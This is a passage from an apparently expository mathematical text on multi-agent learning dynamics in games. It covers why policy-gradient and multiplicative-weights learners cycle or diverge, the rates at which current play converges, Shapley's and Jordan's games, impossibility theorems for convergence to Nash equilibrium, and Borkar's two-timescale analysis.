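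This outward drift is general. In *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) prove that when there is an equilibrium with all probabilities positive, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from it, a measure of how far the policies are from the equilibrium, never falls. Without such an equilibrium, play approaches the smallest face of the strategy space that contains all equilibria, then drifts away from the equilibria within that face.

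Cheung's *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* assumes that payoffs lie between −1 and 1, that step sizes are constant and at most ¼ but may differ between players, and that play starts at a point that is not an equilibrium and where all probabilities are positive. Under these conditions, for every δ > 0 there is a time after which at least one action probability is below δ at every step. If the game has two players, a unique equilibrium with all probabilities positive, and small enough steps, the run does not settle at a corner, because at least two probabilities keep rising above a fixed level and falling arbitrarily close to zero.

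By Cheung's bounds, each increase is proportional to η² and to the variance of the payoffs across a player's actions. The total increase is therefore finite if both players use the same shrinking step sizes and the squares of those sizes have a finite sum. In that case the run stays away from the edges, as the xy run does with steps 1/n.

These results assume that each player knows the expected payoff of all its actions. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) studies players who instead see what every action would have earned against the opponent's sampled action. With exact payoffs, a run that starts at equilibrium stays there, but sampling moves it away. In matching pennies with η = 0.1, the first round changes p from 0.5 to 0.55 or 0.45. In games where some equilibrium has only positive, rational probabilities, the share of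 time that a run spends in any closed region in the interior of the strategy space goes to zero. In two-player games, the players end up playing nearly pure strategies almost all the time, even in matching pennies, where the only equilibrium is an even mix.

### Why the average settles when current play does not

For the replicator dynamic, a one-line calculation shows that the average converges. Since ℓ₁ moves at speed 4q−2, integrating over a time T gives

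average of q = ½ + (ℓ₁(T) − ℓ₁(0)) / (4T).

On a closed orbit ℓ₁ stays bounded, so the average of q over time T approaches ½ at the rate 1/T. On the orbit through (0.6, 0.75), ℓ₁ stays between −1.18 and 1.18, so after 100 units of time the average of q is within 0.006 of ½, although q itself still swings between 0.24 and 0.76.

The general argument uses regret, which is how much more per round a player's best fixed action would have earned than the player did. In a zero-sum game the two players' earnings cancel, so their regrets add up to the duality gap of the averaged policies. This gap is the sum of what each player could gain by switching, and it is zero only at equilibrium. A bound due to Sylvain Sorin, which Cheung quotes, limits each replicator player's regret after time T to ln(1/m)/T, where m is the player's smallest initial probability. Starting from (0.6, 0.75), the gap of the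 averaged policies is therefore at most 2.3/T, or 0.023 after 100 units of time, while the gap of the current policies never falls below 0.53.

The argument does not require the policies to settle. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists zero-sum and other games where it holds while play diverges, cycles or is chaotic. With a constant step size η, the standard bound on regret has an extra term proportional to η. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) shows that for gradient steps in two-by-two games the regret still vanishes, although play reaches the boundary and stays there. Each lap adds a roughly constant amount of energy and takes time proportional to the size of the spiral. The scores therefore grow like √T, so the average error after dividing by T is about 1/√T.

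Average play is much less informative outside zero-sum games, where low regret only brings the frequencies of joint actions close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a distribution from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite an example in which such a distribution uses only strictly dominated actions, meaning that each earns less than some alternative whatever the other players do.

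Even in zero-sum games, the average policy is hard to use when the policies are neural networks. For a payoff table, it is a short list of probabilities that a player can update after each round. A network's policy is a nonlinear function of its weights, so averaging the weights does not average the behaviour. This happens even with one parameter. Two softmax policies that play heads with probabilities 0.99 and 0.5 have an average probability of 0.745, but averaging their log-odds gives a policy that plays heads with probability 0.91. One could store every past network and draw one at random before each episode, but the memory needed grows with the length of the run. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) gives this difficulty as one reason for the interest in last-iterate convergence, where the current policies approach equilibrium.

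### Steps that turn the orbit inward

For the objective xy, each extra-gradient step multiplies the squared radius by 1−η²+η⁴ instead of 1+η². At η = 0.1, this halves the squared radius in about 70 steps. Optimistic steps have almost the same effect.

Extra-gradient's inward pull is of order η², like the outward push of plain gradient steps, so its total effect is also limited if the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum. With steps 1/n and no noise, extra-gradient settles on a circle with 0.74 times its initial radius. Without noise, it converges to the origin only if the squares have an infinite sum, as with constant steps.

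With noisy gradients, larger steps do not help either. Each step removes about η²r² from the squared radius r² and adds about η²σ², so the run hovers about σ from the equilibrium whatever the step size. Hsieh and colleagues mention variance reduction and variable step sizes as remedies. A trial step γ much longer than the actual step η works because each update then removes about 2ηγr² while still adding only about η²σ². With γ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, the squared distance settles near 0.005σ².

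Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that optimistic multiplicative weights converges in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium, but convergence can be extremely slow. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) shows that the divergence from a unique equilibrium with all probabilities positive shrinks exponentially, at a rate of order e^(−1/δ), where δ is the smallest equilibrium probability. It also proves a matching lower bound. Ignoring constants, the rate is 0.14 for δ = ½ and 0.000045 for δ = 0.1, about 3,000 times smaller. When the equilibrium is near an edge, the run spends many steps near that edge, where the energy is almost flat and each step removes very little of it.

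Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that in some games the current policies stay far from equilibrium in probability at every step of a finite horizon. The best iterate's duality gap, however, shrinks at a rate of about t^(−1/2) in every two-by-two game. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) applies the optimistic method to training language models on human preferences, which need not be transitive. It proves that convergence is exponentially fast after an initial phase if some equilibrium gives every option positive probability.

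Entropy regularisation also bends the orbit inward, by rewarding each player for randomness. In matching pennies with an entropy bonus of strength τ, player 1's log-odds ℓ₁ change at the rate 4q − 2 − τℓ₁ and player 2's log-odds ℓ₂ at the rate −(4p−2) − τℓ₂. The quantity −½ ln[p(1−p)q(1−q)] then falls at the rate τ[(p−½)ℓ₁ + (q−½)ℓ₂], which is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium the eigenvalues are −τ ± i, and at τ = 0.1 each lap shortens the distance by almost half. The equilibrium is therefore an attractor, and nearby runs with small, shrinking steps converge to it. With a constant step size η, the inward pull outweighs the outward push as long as η is less than about 2τ.

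*On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte et al., 2024) shows that this flow converges to a single point in every network of pairwise zero-sum games, for any positive τ. The point is a quantal response equilibrium, where each player's policy is a softmax of its payoffs divided by τ, and it generally differs slightly from the Nash equilibrium. For example, if player 1 wins 2 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, both players show heads with probability 0.4 at the Nash equilibrium. With τ = 0.1, they settle at 0.409 and 0.393, where they could gain 0.015 and 0.017 by switching to a best response. Lowering τ reduces this bias but also weakens the pull toward the equilibrium.

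### How fast current play can converge

Most independent learners see only the payoff of the action they played. Fiegel and colleagues prove that this slows the convergence of current play. In their two-by-two games, player 2's equilibrium is always an even mix, and player 1 has to find out whether the payoffs of one action are shifted by +ε or −ε. If player 2 plays its first action with probability ½ + d, player 1's expected loss from that action differs by only 4dε between the two cases. Player 1 therefore gets less of the information it needs to approach equilibrium as player 2 gets closer to it. If player 2 stays far from equilibrium, player 1 can detect an ε of about t^(−1/2) after t rounds. If d has to shrink like t^(−1/4), player 1 can detect only shifts of about t^(−1/4) or more.

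| What a player observes | Gap of averaged policies | Gap of current policies |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs of all its actions | 1/t | 1/t |
| Its own payoff only | t^(−1/2) | t^(−1/4) |
| Its own payoff and the opponent's action | t^(−1/2) | t^(−1/2) |

These are the best rates that hold for every payoff table, up to constants and logarithms. The t^(−1/4) rate is for guarantees that hold with high probability. In expectation the rate is t^(−1/3), according to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (2026). Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds at t^(−1/2) and 100 million at t^(−1/4). Seeing the opponent's actions helps because a player can then estimate the whole table and play its equilibrium.

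*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) makes play converge by having players play the running averages of another learning process. Because payoffs are linear, a player who sees the payoffs of all its actions can work out what that process would have observed. A player who sees only the payoff it received must first estimate the payoffs of its other actions. The method works for tabular policies, but with neural networks the problem of averaging policies returns.

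*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence at rate t^(−1/4) without averaging. The algorithm is close to policy gradient: it uses the same estimate as REINFORCE but adds a penalty −Σ ln pᵢ on small probabilities, which also determines the size of each step. Up to a logarithmic factor, the strength of the penalty falls like t^(−1/4) and the learning rate like t^(−3/4). The learning rates satisfy both conditions of the limit-set theorem. The inward pull at each round is of order 1/t, and these terms have an infinite sum, so the penalty can keep drawing the run inward while its bias disappears. With high probability the bound holds at every round, although the constants in the proof are large. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) proves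 the same rate for games with states, assuming that play reaches every state often enough.

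## Attractors that contain no Nash equilibrium

In matching pennies, the equilibrium neither attracts nor repels the flow, so where a run ends up depends on the details of the steps. In many other games, the equilibrium repels the flow, and the attractor is something else, such as a cycle or a rest point where a player could still gain by switching strategies. With small, shrinking steps, any gradient method that follows this flow will probably end up at such an attractor if its run comes near it.

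### Shapley's game

Lloyd Shapley published the first well-known example in 1964. Two players each have three actions. Player 1 wins 1 by choosing the same action as player 2. Player 2 wins 1 by choosing the action after player 1's, where action 1 comes after action 3.

| | Player 2: action 1 | Player 2: action 2 | Player 2: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: action 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
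| **Player 1: action 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1: action 3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

At the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3, and each wins a third of the time. If instead both choose action 1, player 1 wins and player 2 would do better with action 2. Once player 2 switches, player 1 would also do better with action 2. If the players keep switching this way, play moves from (1,1) through (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3) and (3,1) back to (1,1), and never reaches the three cells where both players get nothing.

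Gradient learners move away from the equilibrium. For natural policy gradient, whose flow is the replicator dynamic, the eigenvalues at the equilibrium are 0.167 ± 0.289i and −0.167 ± 0.289i. Because the first pair has positive real part, almost every nearby trajectory spirals outwards, and its distance from the equilibrium grows about 38-fold with each turn. The ordinary softmax gradient has the same eigenvalues divided by three, and at the equilibrium the noise in the gradient estimates pushes in every direction that changes the policies. By Pemantle's theorem, a run with suitably shrinking step sizes therefore converges to the equilibrium with probability zero.

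The replicator trajectories approach the six-cell cycle instead. A replicator player's policy is a softmax of its accumulated payoffs, so when play is far from equilibrium, the player nearly always chooses the action with the highest total. While play stays near (1,1), player 2's total for action 2 grows by 1 per unit of time and its other totals stay constant. Player 2 switches when action 2 catches up with action 1. Meanwhile, player 1's total for action 1 has grown, so player 1 takes longer to switch away from it. Each visit to a cell therefore lasts as long as the previous visit plus the one two visits before that. After three visits of length 1, the next ones last 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 13, 19 and 28. The ratio between successive visits approaches 1.466, so each lap takes almost ten times as long as the last.

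Shapley's own argument was about fictitious play, an older rule in which each player best-responds to the opponent's past action frequencies. This is equivalent to playing the action with the highest accumulated payoff, so the same visit lengths apply.

In each cell of the cycle exactly one player wins, and the wins alternate. The two players' average payoffs therefore add up to nearly 1, compared with 2/3 at the equilibrium, and each player averages about ½. The averages do not converge, because each visit to a cell lasts longer than the one before. Player 1's average oscillates between 0.41 and 0.59 and player 2's moves in the opposite direction, but both stay above the equilibrium payoff of 1/3.

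These are averages over flow time, which match averages over rounds if the step size is constant. With steps 1/n, the number of rounds grows exponentially with flow time, so the latest visit outweighs all the earlier ones combined. Each player's average over rounds then swings between almost 0 and almost 1, although the players' averages still sum to about 1.

The averaged policies, which converge in zero-sum games, also keep cycling here. The share of time that player 1 has spent on a given action swings between 0.13 and 0.59. According to *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (2007), this is typical, since for almost all payoff tables fictitious play cannot converge in a cyclic pattern to a mixed equilibrium in which both players use more than two actions.

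Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, prove that a cycle of pure outcomes is stable under fictitious play exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic. An eigenvalue test decides in polynomial time whether a given cycle is stable. They also prove that a cycle is an attractor of the replicator dynamic if every switch out of it lowers the payoff of the player who switches. The payoffs above narrowly fail this condition, because at (1,1) player 2 could switch to action 3 without lowering their payoff. If the payoffs in the three unvisited cells are −0.01 instead of 0, the ties disappear and the six-cell cycle is an attractor.

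A game that Jordan published in 1993 has the same structure with three players and two actions each. Player 1 wins by matching player 2, player 2 by matching player 3, and player 3 by differing from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses either action with equal probability and wins half the time. Profitable switches form a cycle through six of the eight outcomes. Two of the three players win in each of those six, so the average payoff is 2/3. Biggar and Papadimitriou cite work by Robert Kleinberg and colleagues on a family of such games in which the payoff on the cycle can exceed the equilibrium payoff by an arbitrarily large amount.

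*Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* (2013) reports that payoffs along such cycles usually exceed the equilibrium payoff in some parts of the cycle and fall below it in others. In some games, fictitious play typically earns less on average than equilibrium play. The cycle and the equilibrium may also have no actions in common. *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012) constructs a game with six actions whose only equilibrium mixes actions 1, 2 and 3. From almost every starting point, the continuous-time version of fictitious play ends on a triangular cycle among actions 4, 5 and 6.

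### A cycle in an almost bilinear game

Zero-sum games can have attracting cycles too, if the players' payoffs are curved. Hsieh and colleagues add a small term to the objective xy:

Φ(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4).

One player changes x to lower Φ and the other changes y to raise it, at equal speeds. The flow is

dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x + ε(y − y³).

For ε = 0 the flow follows circles around the origin. For small ε > 0 it still goes round in near-circles, but the radius r slowly changes. Half the squared radius changes at the rate x·dx/dt + y·dy/dt. The terms −xy and xy cancel, which leaves ε(y² − y⁴). Over one turn of a circle of radius r, the average of y² is r²/2 and the average of y⁴ is 3r⁴/8. The squared radius therefore changes at an average rate of

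2ε(r²/2 − 3r⁴/8) = εr²(1 − ¾r²).

This rate is positive for r² below 4/3 and negative above it, so trajectories from both sides approach a cycle with r² close to 4/3. At ε = 0.01, a deviation in r² shrinks by about 6% per lap. A trajectory starting at r² = 0.1 takes about 75 laps to reach r² = 1.2. Hsieh and colleagues prove with a contour integral that the cycle exists when ε is small enough.

The origin is the only rest point, and it repels the flow because its eigenvalues are approximately ε/2 ± i. It is not an equilibrium, because at x = 0 the maximising player's payoff has a local minimum at y = 0, and moving to y = 1 would gain ε/4. Unlike a finite game, this one has no Nash equilibrium, not even a local one.

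With a constant step size η, extra-gradient's inward pull multiplies r² by about 1 − η² per step, while the extra term multiplies it by about 1 + ηε(1 − ¾r²). These effects balance at r² = (4/3)(1 − η/ε). Plain gradient steps push outwards, by a factor of about 1 + η², so they balance at r² = (4/3)(1 + η/ε). With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the values in Hsieh and colleagues' constant-step runs, extra-gradient should circle near r² = 1.20 and plain gradient steps near r² = 1.47. As the step size shrinks, both approach 4/3. If η is larger than ε, extra-gradient reaches the origin, where the maximising player is at a local minimum of its own payoff.

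Some methods that change the direction or scale of the steps also end at the origin. Hsieh and colleagues found that, with default settings, Adam, which rescales each step using averages of past gradients, somewhat reduced the cycling but converged to the origin. Consensus optimisation, which adds a pull towards points with small gradients, did the same. Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether cycles like this one occur in large-scale training.

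### A stable point behind an unstable cycle

Reversing the sign of the added term reverses the radial motion. Trajectories that start inside the cycle then spiral into the origin, and those that start outside move away. The cycle becomes a barrier between them. Hsieh and colleagues build an objective in which a barrier of this kind surrounds a stable point and a second, attracting cycle lies further out:

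Φ(x, y) = x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y), with φ(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6.

The only rest point is near (0.08, 0.41). Its eigenvalues are about −0.045 ± 0.91i, so it weakly attracts nearby trajectories. The flow points outwards everywhere on the circle r² = 1.3 around the origin and inwards on the circle r² = 4. No rest point lies between these circles, so the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem for flows in the plane implies that there is a cycle between them that attracts trajectories.

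Reversing time shows that there is an inner cycle. Trajectories then leave the rest point but cannot cross the circle r² = 1.3 from inside, so they must approach a cycle within it. In forward time that cycle repels them. It lies only about 0.2 from the rest point, and a run that starts outside it ends up on the outer cycle. With enough gradient noise, even a run that starts inside the inner cycle will probably cross it, unless its steps are small.

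The shielded point is not a Nash equilibrium, although Hsieh and colleagues call it desirable and other work on min-max problems usually aims for such points. With x fixed at 0.08, the maximising player's payoff has a local minimum at y = 0.41, and moving to y = 1.32 would raise the payoff by about 0.30. The point is stable only because the minimising player reacts whenever y moves.

### Rest points and equilibria do not match

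Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, study how often the rest points that attract gradient learners can differ from Nash equilibria. Each player chooses a vector and updates it by gradient descent on its own cost. The learners can settle at rest points that are not Nash equilibria, and they are not attracted to every Nash equilibrium.

A two-number zero-sum game is enough for the first case. Suppose player 1 chooses x₁ to lower f and player 2 chooses x₂ to raise it, where

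f = x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂²/2.

The flow is dx₁/dt = −2x₁ − 2x₂ and dx₂/dt = 2x₁ + x₂. Its eigenvalues at the origin are −0.5 ± 1.32i, so the origin attracts every trajectory. The origin is not a Nash equilibrium, however, because if player 1 stays at x₁ = 0, player 2 gains by moving in either direction. Moving to x₂ = 1, for example, gains 0.5. Player 1's best reply to that move is x₁ = −1, which turns the gain into a loss of 0.5. When both players learn simultaneously, player 1 starts to adapt while x₂ is still moving, which changes player 2's gradient and pushes x₂ back. The example still holds after small changes to the coefficients, and Mazumdar and colleagues describe families of such games, both zero-sum and general-sum.

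For the second case, let both players minimize the same function, x₁²/2 + 2x₁x₂ + x₂²/2. If one player is at 0, the other does best at 0, so the origin is an equilibrium. The flow has eigenvalues −3 and 1 there. From (0.1, −0.1), player 1 moves up and player 2 moves down, so both move away from the origin. Only starting points with x₁ = x₂ converge to the origin.

Mazumdar and colleagues prove that this behaviour is general for saddle points, where the flow attracts in some directions and repels in others. If the players take exact gradient steps below a size set by the curvature of their costs, the starting points that lead to a saddle have measure zero, even if each player has its own step size. With noisy gradients, they prove that a run avoids saddles with probability 1, under conditions like those of Pemantle's theorem. The players therefore almost never converge to an equilibrium that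 is a saddle, however close to it they start.

In a potential game, the players can miss some equilibria, but any rest point that attracts them is a local equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium where each player's cost curves strictly upwards in its own choices always attracts nearby runs. General-sum games have neither guarantee. They allow any long-run behaviour that a smooth flow can have, because one can assign each coordinate of the flow to its own player and choose a cost whose gradient produces the required motion. Mazumdar and colleagues note that the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, is the gradient flow of such a game with three players.

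### Linear-quadratic games

The games above are small constructions, so one could suspect that they are rare exceptions. Mazumdar and colleagues tested this on linear-quadratic games, a standard benchmark from control theory. The state is a vector z, and each player pushes it with a control uᵢ:

z(t+1) = A z(t) + B₁u₁(t) + B₂u₂(t).

Each player uses a linear policy uᵢ = −Kᵢz, and its cost is a sum over time of quadratic penalties on the state and on its own control. With one player, policy gradient converges to the optimal controller.

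In their experiment the state has two components and each control is a single number, so each policy has two parameters. They fixed B₁, B₂ and player 1's costs, and varied two weights in player 2's cost, q on the second state component and r on player 2's own control. For each setting they drew 1,000 random matrices A with entries between 0 and 1, computed a global equilibrium numerically for each game, and checked the eigenvalues of the gradient flow there. They repeated the whole procedure ten times. Depending on the weights, the equilibrium was a saddle in up to about 25% of the games. The lower figure is less clear, because they give a range of 0 to 25% but also write that the share was at least 5% for all the weights they tested.

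The experiment checks only the local behaviour at the equilibrium, so it does not show where learners go instead. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, 2019) addresses this question. In linear quadratic games, every rest point of the gradient flow is a global equilibrium, so a run that avoids every equilibrium cannot settle at any point. The paper gives sufficient conditions for avoidance and generates many games that satisfy them. In the simulations of those games, the players converged to limit cycles, and the time average over a cycle was not an equilibrium either.

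The zero-sum version has better convergence guarantees if the players do not update simultaneously. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) studies a leader-follower scheme. If the leader takes natural gradient steps, the policies converge globally to the equilibrium, though slower than exponentially. If the leader uses a quasi-Newton method, which also accounts for curvature, convergence is quadratic. The players must agree on their roles in advance, so they are not strongly independent.

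### No uncoupled rule converges in every game

A better learning rule might avoid these failures, but no rule for independent learners can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves this for all uncoupled dynamics. Independent learners are uncoupled because each one's motion can depend on its own payoffs and the current joint policy, but not on the other players' payoffs.

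Jordan's game shows why. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the three players' probabilities of heads. Suppose that a smooth uncoupled rule converges to the equilibrium in this game and in all similar games. Player 1 is rewarded for matching player 2, so it is indifferent between its actions whenever p₂ = ½. Take any joint policy with p₂ = ½ near the equilibrium. We can change the other players' payoffs so that player 2 is indifferent at this policy's p₃ and player 3 is indifferent at this policy's p₁. This joint policy is then the only equilibrium of the changed game, so the rule must be at rest there in that game.

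Player 1's own payoffs have not changed, so player 1 must also be at rest at this joint policy in the original game. Near the equilibrium, player 1's speed is therefore zero whenever p₂ = ½, whatever p₁ and p₃ are. To first order, it depends only on p₂. By the same argument, player 2's speed depends only on p₃ and player 3's only on p₁. The Jacobian at the equilibrium must look like this:

| | per unit of p₁ | per unit of p₂ | per unit of p₃ |
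|---|---|---|---|
| **change in player 1's speed** | 0 | α | 0 |
| **change in player 2's speed** | 0 | 0 | β |
| **change in player 3's speed** | γ | 0 | 0 |

The eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the equilibrium are the three cube roots of αβγ. If αβγ is not zero, the roots lie 120° apart around the origin, so at least one has positive real part and the flow leaves the equilibrium. If αβγ is zero, all three eigenvalues are zero, and the rule does not converge to the equilibrium exponentially.

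For the replicator dynamic, α and β are ½ and γ is −½, which gives the eigenvalues −0.5 and 0.25 ± 0.43i. Choosing another uncoupled rule changes α, β and γ but cannot make the zero entries nonzero. To stabilise the equilibrium, player 1's motion would have to depend on the other players' payoffs.

### No continuous rule converges in every game

Coupled rules are still possible, such as a central program that knows all the payoffs and moves all the players. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) shows that these fail in some games too. The theorem covers any deterministic rule that moves the joint policy continuously, in continuous time or in steps, and stays at rest at every Nash equilibrium. Such a rule is Nash-convergent if there is a continuous function V that falls along every trajectory outside the equilibria and is constant on each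 connected set of equilibria. No such rule is Nash-convergent for the following game, which Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens introduced in 1986.

| | Player 2: action 1 | Player 2: action 2 | Player 2: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: action 1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1: action 2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Player 1: action 3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

For either player, action 1 is never worse than the others. Action 2 does equally well only if the opponent never plays action 1, and action 3 only if the opponent never plays action 3. The pure equilibria are therefore (1,1), (1,3), (2,3), (2,2), (3,2) and (3,1). Each differs from the next, and the last from the first, in one player's action, and every mixture between two such neighbours is also an equilibrium. The game has no other equilibria, so the equilibria form a closed ring of six edges.

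Suppose that a rule carried every joint policy to this ring, with V falling along the way. The set of all joint policies has no holes, so it contains a disc whose edge is the ring. If every point of the disc moves according to the rule, the whole disc eventually lies in a thin tube around the ring, while its edge stays fixed because equilibria are rest points. But no disc with this edge fits inside a thin tube around the ring, just as a soap film across a wire hoop cannot stay close to the wire everywhere. So no such rule exists.

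The published proof uses the Conley index to make the same comparison. This index records the holes in a region that the flow carries into its own interior and shrinks onto a given attractor. All such regions for one attractor have the same index. The ring therefore cannot attract everything, because if it did, the whole policy set and the thin tube would both be such regions, and only the tube has a hole.

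Nash convergence is a stronger condition than every trajectory ending at an equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues describe a flow on a disc whose edge consists of rest points and whose interior points all move straight up. Every trajectory ends on the edge, and the disc could be placed across the ring in the game above. No function V exists for this flow, because V would have to be constant around the edge and also lower at the top of the disc than at the bottom. A chain can follow the flow to the top, return to the bottom along the edge in tiny jumps, and rise again, so the whole disc is chain-transitive. As with the circle that has one rest point, the limit-set theorem would therefore not rule out a noisy run that circulates forever.

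The game is degenerate, meaning that small changes to its payoffs break the ring into separate equilibria. The earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, still extends the theorem to players who want only an approximate equilibrium. The ε-equilibria form a thickened ring. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, Milionis and colleagues computed numerically that the hole survives up to at least ε = 0.09 and closes before 0.12. In the table's units, ε = 0.09 means a player could gain up to 0.27 by changing strategy.

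The extended theorem covers a set of games with positive measure. If ε = 0.03 and all eighteen payoffs change by much less than that, every equilibrium of the original game is still an ε-equilibrium of the changed game, and every ε-equilibrium of the changed game was a 0.09-equilibrium of the original. The changed game's set of ε-equilibria therefore also goes around the hole. According to the published version, however, this result needs the stronger assumption that the learning rule is at rest at every approximate equilibrium. Policy gradient keeps moving at most of these points, so the extended theorem does not directly apply to it.

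### Rules that escape the theorems

Milionis and colleagues give a convergent rule for non-degenerate games, which have an odd number of separate equilibria. The rule fixes one equilibrium in advance and moves the joint policy straight towards it, at a speed proportional to the sum of what each player could gain by switching strategy. In matching pennies at p = 0.6 and q = 0.75, these gains are 0.4 and 0.3, so the joint policy moves towards (½, ½) at 0.7 times a constant. The speed is zero at every equilibrium, so all of them are rest points of the rule.

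The rule has to find an equilibrium before anyone moves, which takes exponential time unless the complexity classes P and PPAD are equal, and most computer scientists consider that unlikely. Milionis and colleagues conjecture that no convergent rule can avoid this kind of long computation. The rule is also coupled, since each player's direction depends on an equilibrium that only someone who knows all the payoffs can compute. In Shapley's game it would take the players to the equilibrium, where they earn 1/3 each, less than they would on the cycle.

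Neither theorem rules out random search. A rule that jumps to a uniformly random joint policy at every step eventually comes arbitrarily close to an equilibrium. In matching pennies, about 1% of joint policies are 0.1-equilibria, so reaching one takes about 100 jumps on average, but the number of jumps grows exponentially with the size of the game. The players must also recognise an equilibrium when they reach it, or they will jump away.

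In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), Hart and Mas-Colell show that uncoupled players can reach a Nash equilibrium if they combine random experimentation with some memory. If a pure equilibrium exists, remembering the last two rounds is enough for play to converge to one with probability 1. Under one such rule, a player repeats its action if everyone did the same thing in the last two rounds and the player's own action was a best response. Otherwise it picks an action at random. Once the players have chosen a pure equilibrium twice in a row, nobody changes action again. With two players and three actions each, two rounds of random choices hit a given equilibrium twice with probability 1/81. The rule requires each player to see the others' actions, and independent policy-gradient learners don't see them.

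Memory alone may not be enough to guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium. The published theorem extends to deterministic rules with memory only under further assumptions, and Milionis and colleagues leave open whether it covers optimistic methods, which remember the previous gradient.

Random search makes large jumps until it finds an equilibrium. The randomness in REINFORCE does not help in this way, because learners with shrinking steps end up following a deterministic, uncoupled flow. In Jordan's game, that flow moves away from the only equilibrium, and the noise there helps push the players off the few trajectories that lead into it.

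## Learning at different speeds: when it restores convergence

If one player learns much more slowly than the other, the faster player can almost finish adapting to each policy the slower one holds. The slower player then learns against an opponent whose behaviour is a function of the slower player's own policy. In some games where the policies cycle at equal learning speeds, this makes them converge.

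### Borkar's theorem

Let x be the slow learner's policy and y the fast learner's. They update

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + bₙ · ( G(xₙ, yₙ) + noise )

yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + aₙ · ( H(xₙ, yₙ) + noise )

For policy gradient, G is the slow player's gradient ∇ₓu₁ and H is the fast player's gradient ∇_y u₂. As before, both step sizes have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, but now bₙ/aₙ must also tend to zero. Vivek Borkar analysed such pairs of updates in 1997, and *Functional Central Limit Theorem for Two Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (Faizal and Borkar, 2023) states the theorem.

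The main assumption concerns the fast learner. For every fixed x, the flow dy/dt = H(x, y) must have a single rest point y*(x) that attracts every starting point, and y*(x) must depend on x in a Lipschitz way. If the run stays bounded, then with probability 1 the gap between yₙ and y*(xₙ) goes to zero, and the limit set of xₙ is a connected chain-transitive set of the smaller flow

dx/dt = G(x, y*(x)).

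The proof applies the pseudotrajectory argument twice. On the fast learner's timescale, x moves at a relative speed bₙ/aₙ, which goes to zero, so the pair (x, y) follows a flow in which x is constant and y converges to y*(x). On the slow learner's timescale, y therefore stays close to y*(x). The difference between the drift of x and G(x, y*(x)) then goes to zero, so x follows the smaller flow ẋ = G(x, y*(x)), and the limit-set theorem applies to x.

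With step sizes aₙ = n^−0.6 for the fast learner and bₙ = n^−0.95 for the slow one, the fast learner covers about 626 units of flow time in a million steps and the slow learner about 20. The ratio of their step sizes grows from 25 at step 10,000 to 126 at step one million. Faizal and Borkar show that if the response attracts exponentially fast and some further conditions hold, the fast learner's distance from its response is typically of order √aₙ, which is 0.016 here after a million steps.

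The smaller flow's lower dimension can be enough to rule out cycles. If the slow player has two actions, x is a single number, and a chain-transitive set of a flow on a line contains only rest points. In zero-sum games, a second argument rules out cycles in any dimension. Suppose x is chosen to raise f and y to lower it, and write g(x) for the value of f after y has responded. When x changes slightly, the resulting change in y has no first-order effect on f, because y is already at a minimum. The slow learner's gradient is therefore the gradient of g, so the learner climbs a single function and cycling stops for the same reason as in a potential game.

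Plain policy gradient in a finite game does not satisfy the assumption, because each player's payoff is linear in its own probabilities. In matching pennies, if player 1 plays heads with probability p, player 2's best response is always tails at p = 0.6 and always heads at p = 0.4, and at p = 0.5 every policy is equally good. An entropy bonus makes the best response change smoothly with p. With a bonus of strength 0.1, player 2 plays heads with probability 0.018 at p = 0.6.

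### Players on separate clocks

Leslie and Collins built a learning rule around Borkar's theorem. Player i keeps an estimate Qᵢ(a) of the payoff of each of its own actions, along with a mixed strategy πᵢ. After each round, with reward Rᵢ, it updates

Qᵢ(a) ← Qᵢ(a) + μₙ · ( Rᵢ − Qᵢ(a) ), for the action a that it played,

πᵢ ← (1 − ηᵢ) · πᵢ + ηᵢ · β(Qᵢ).

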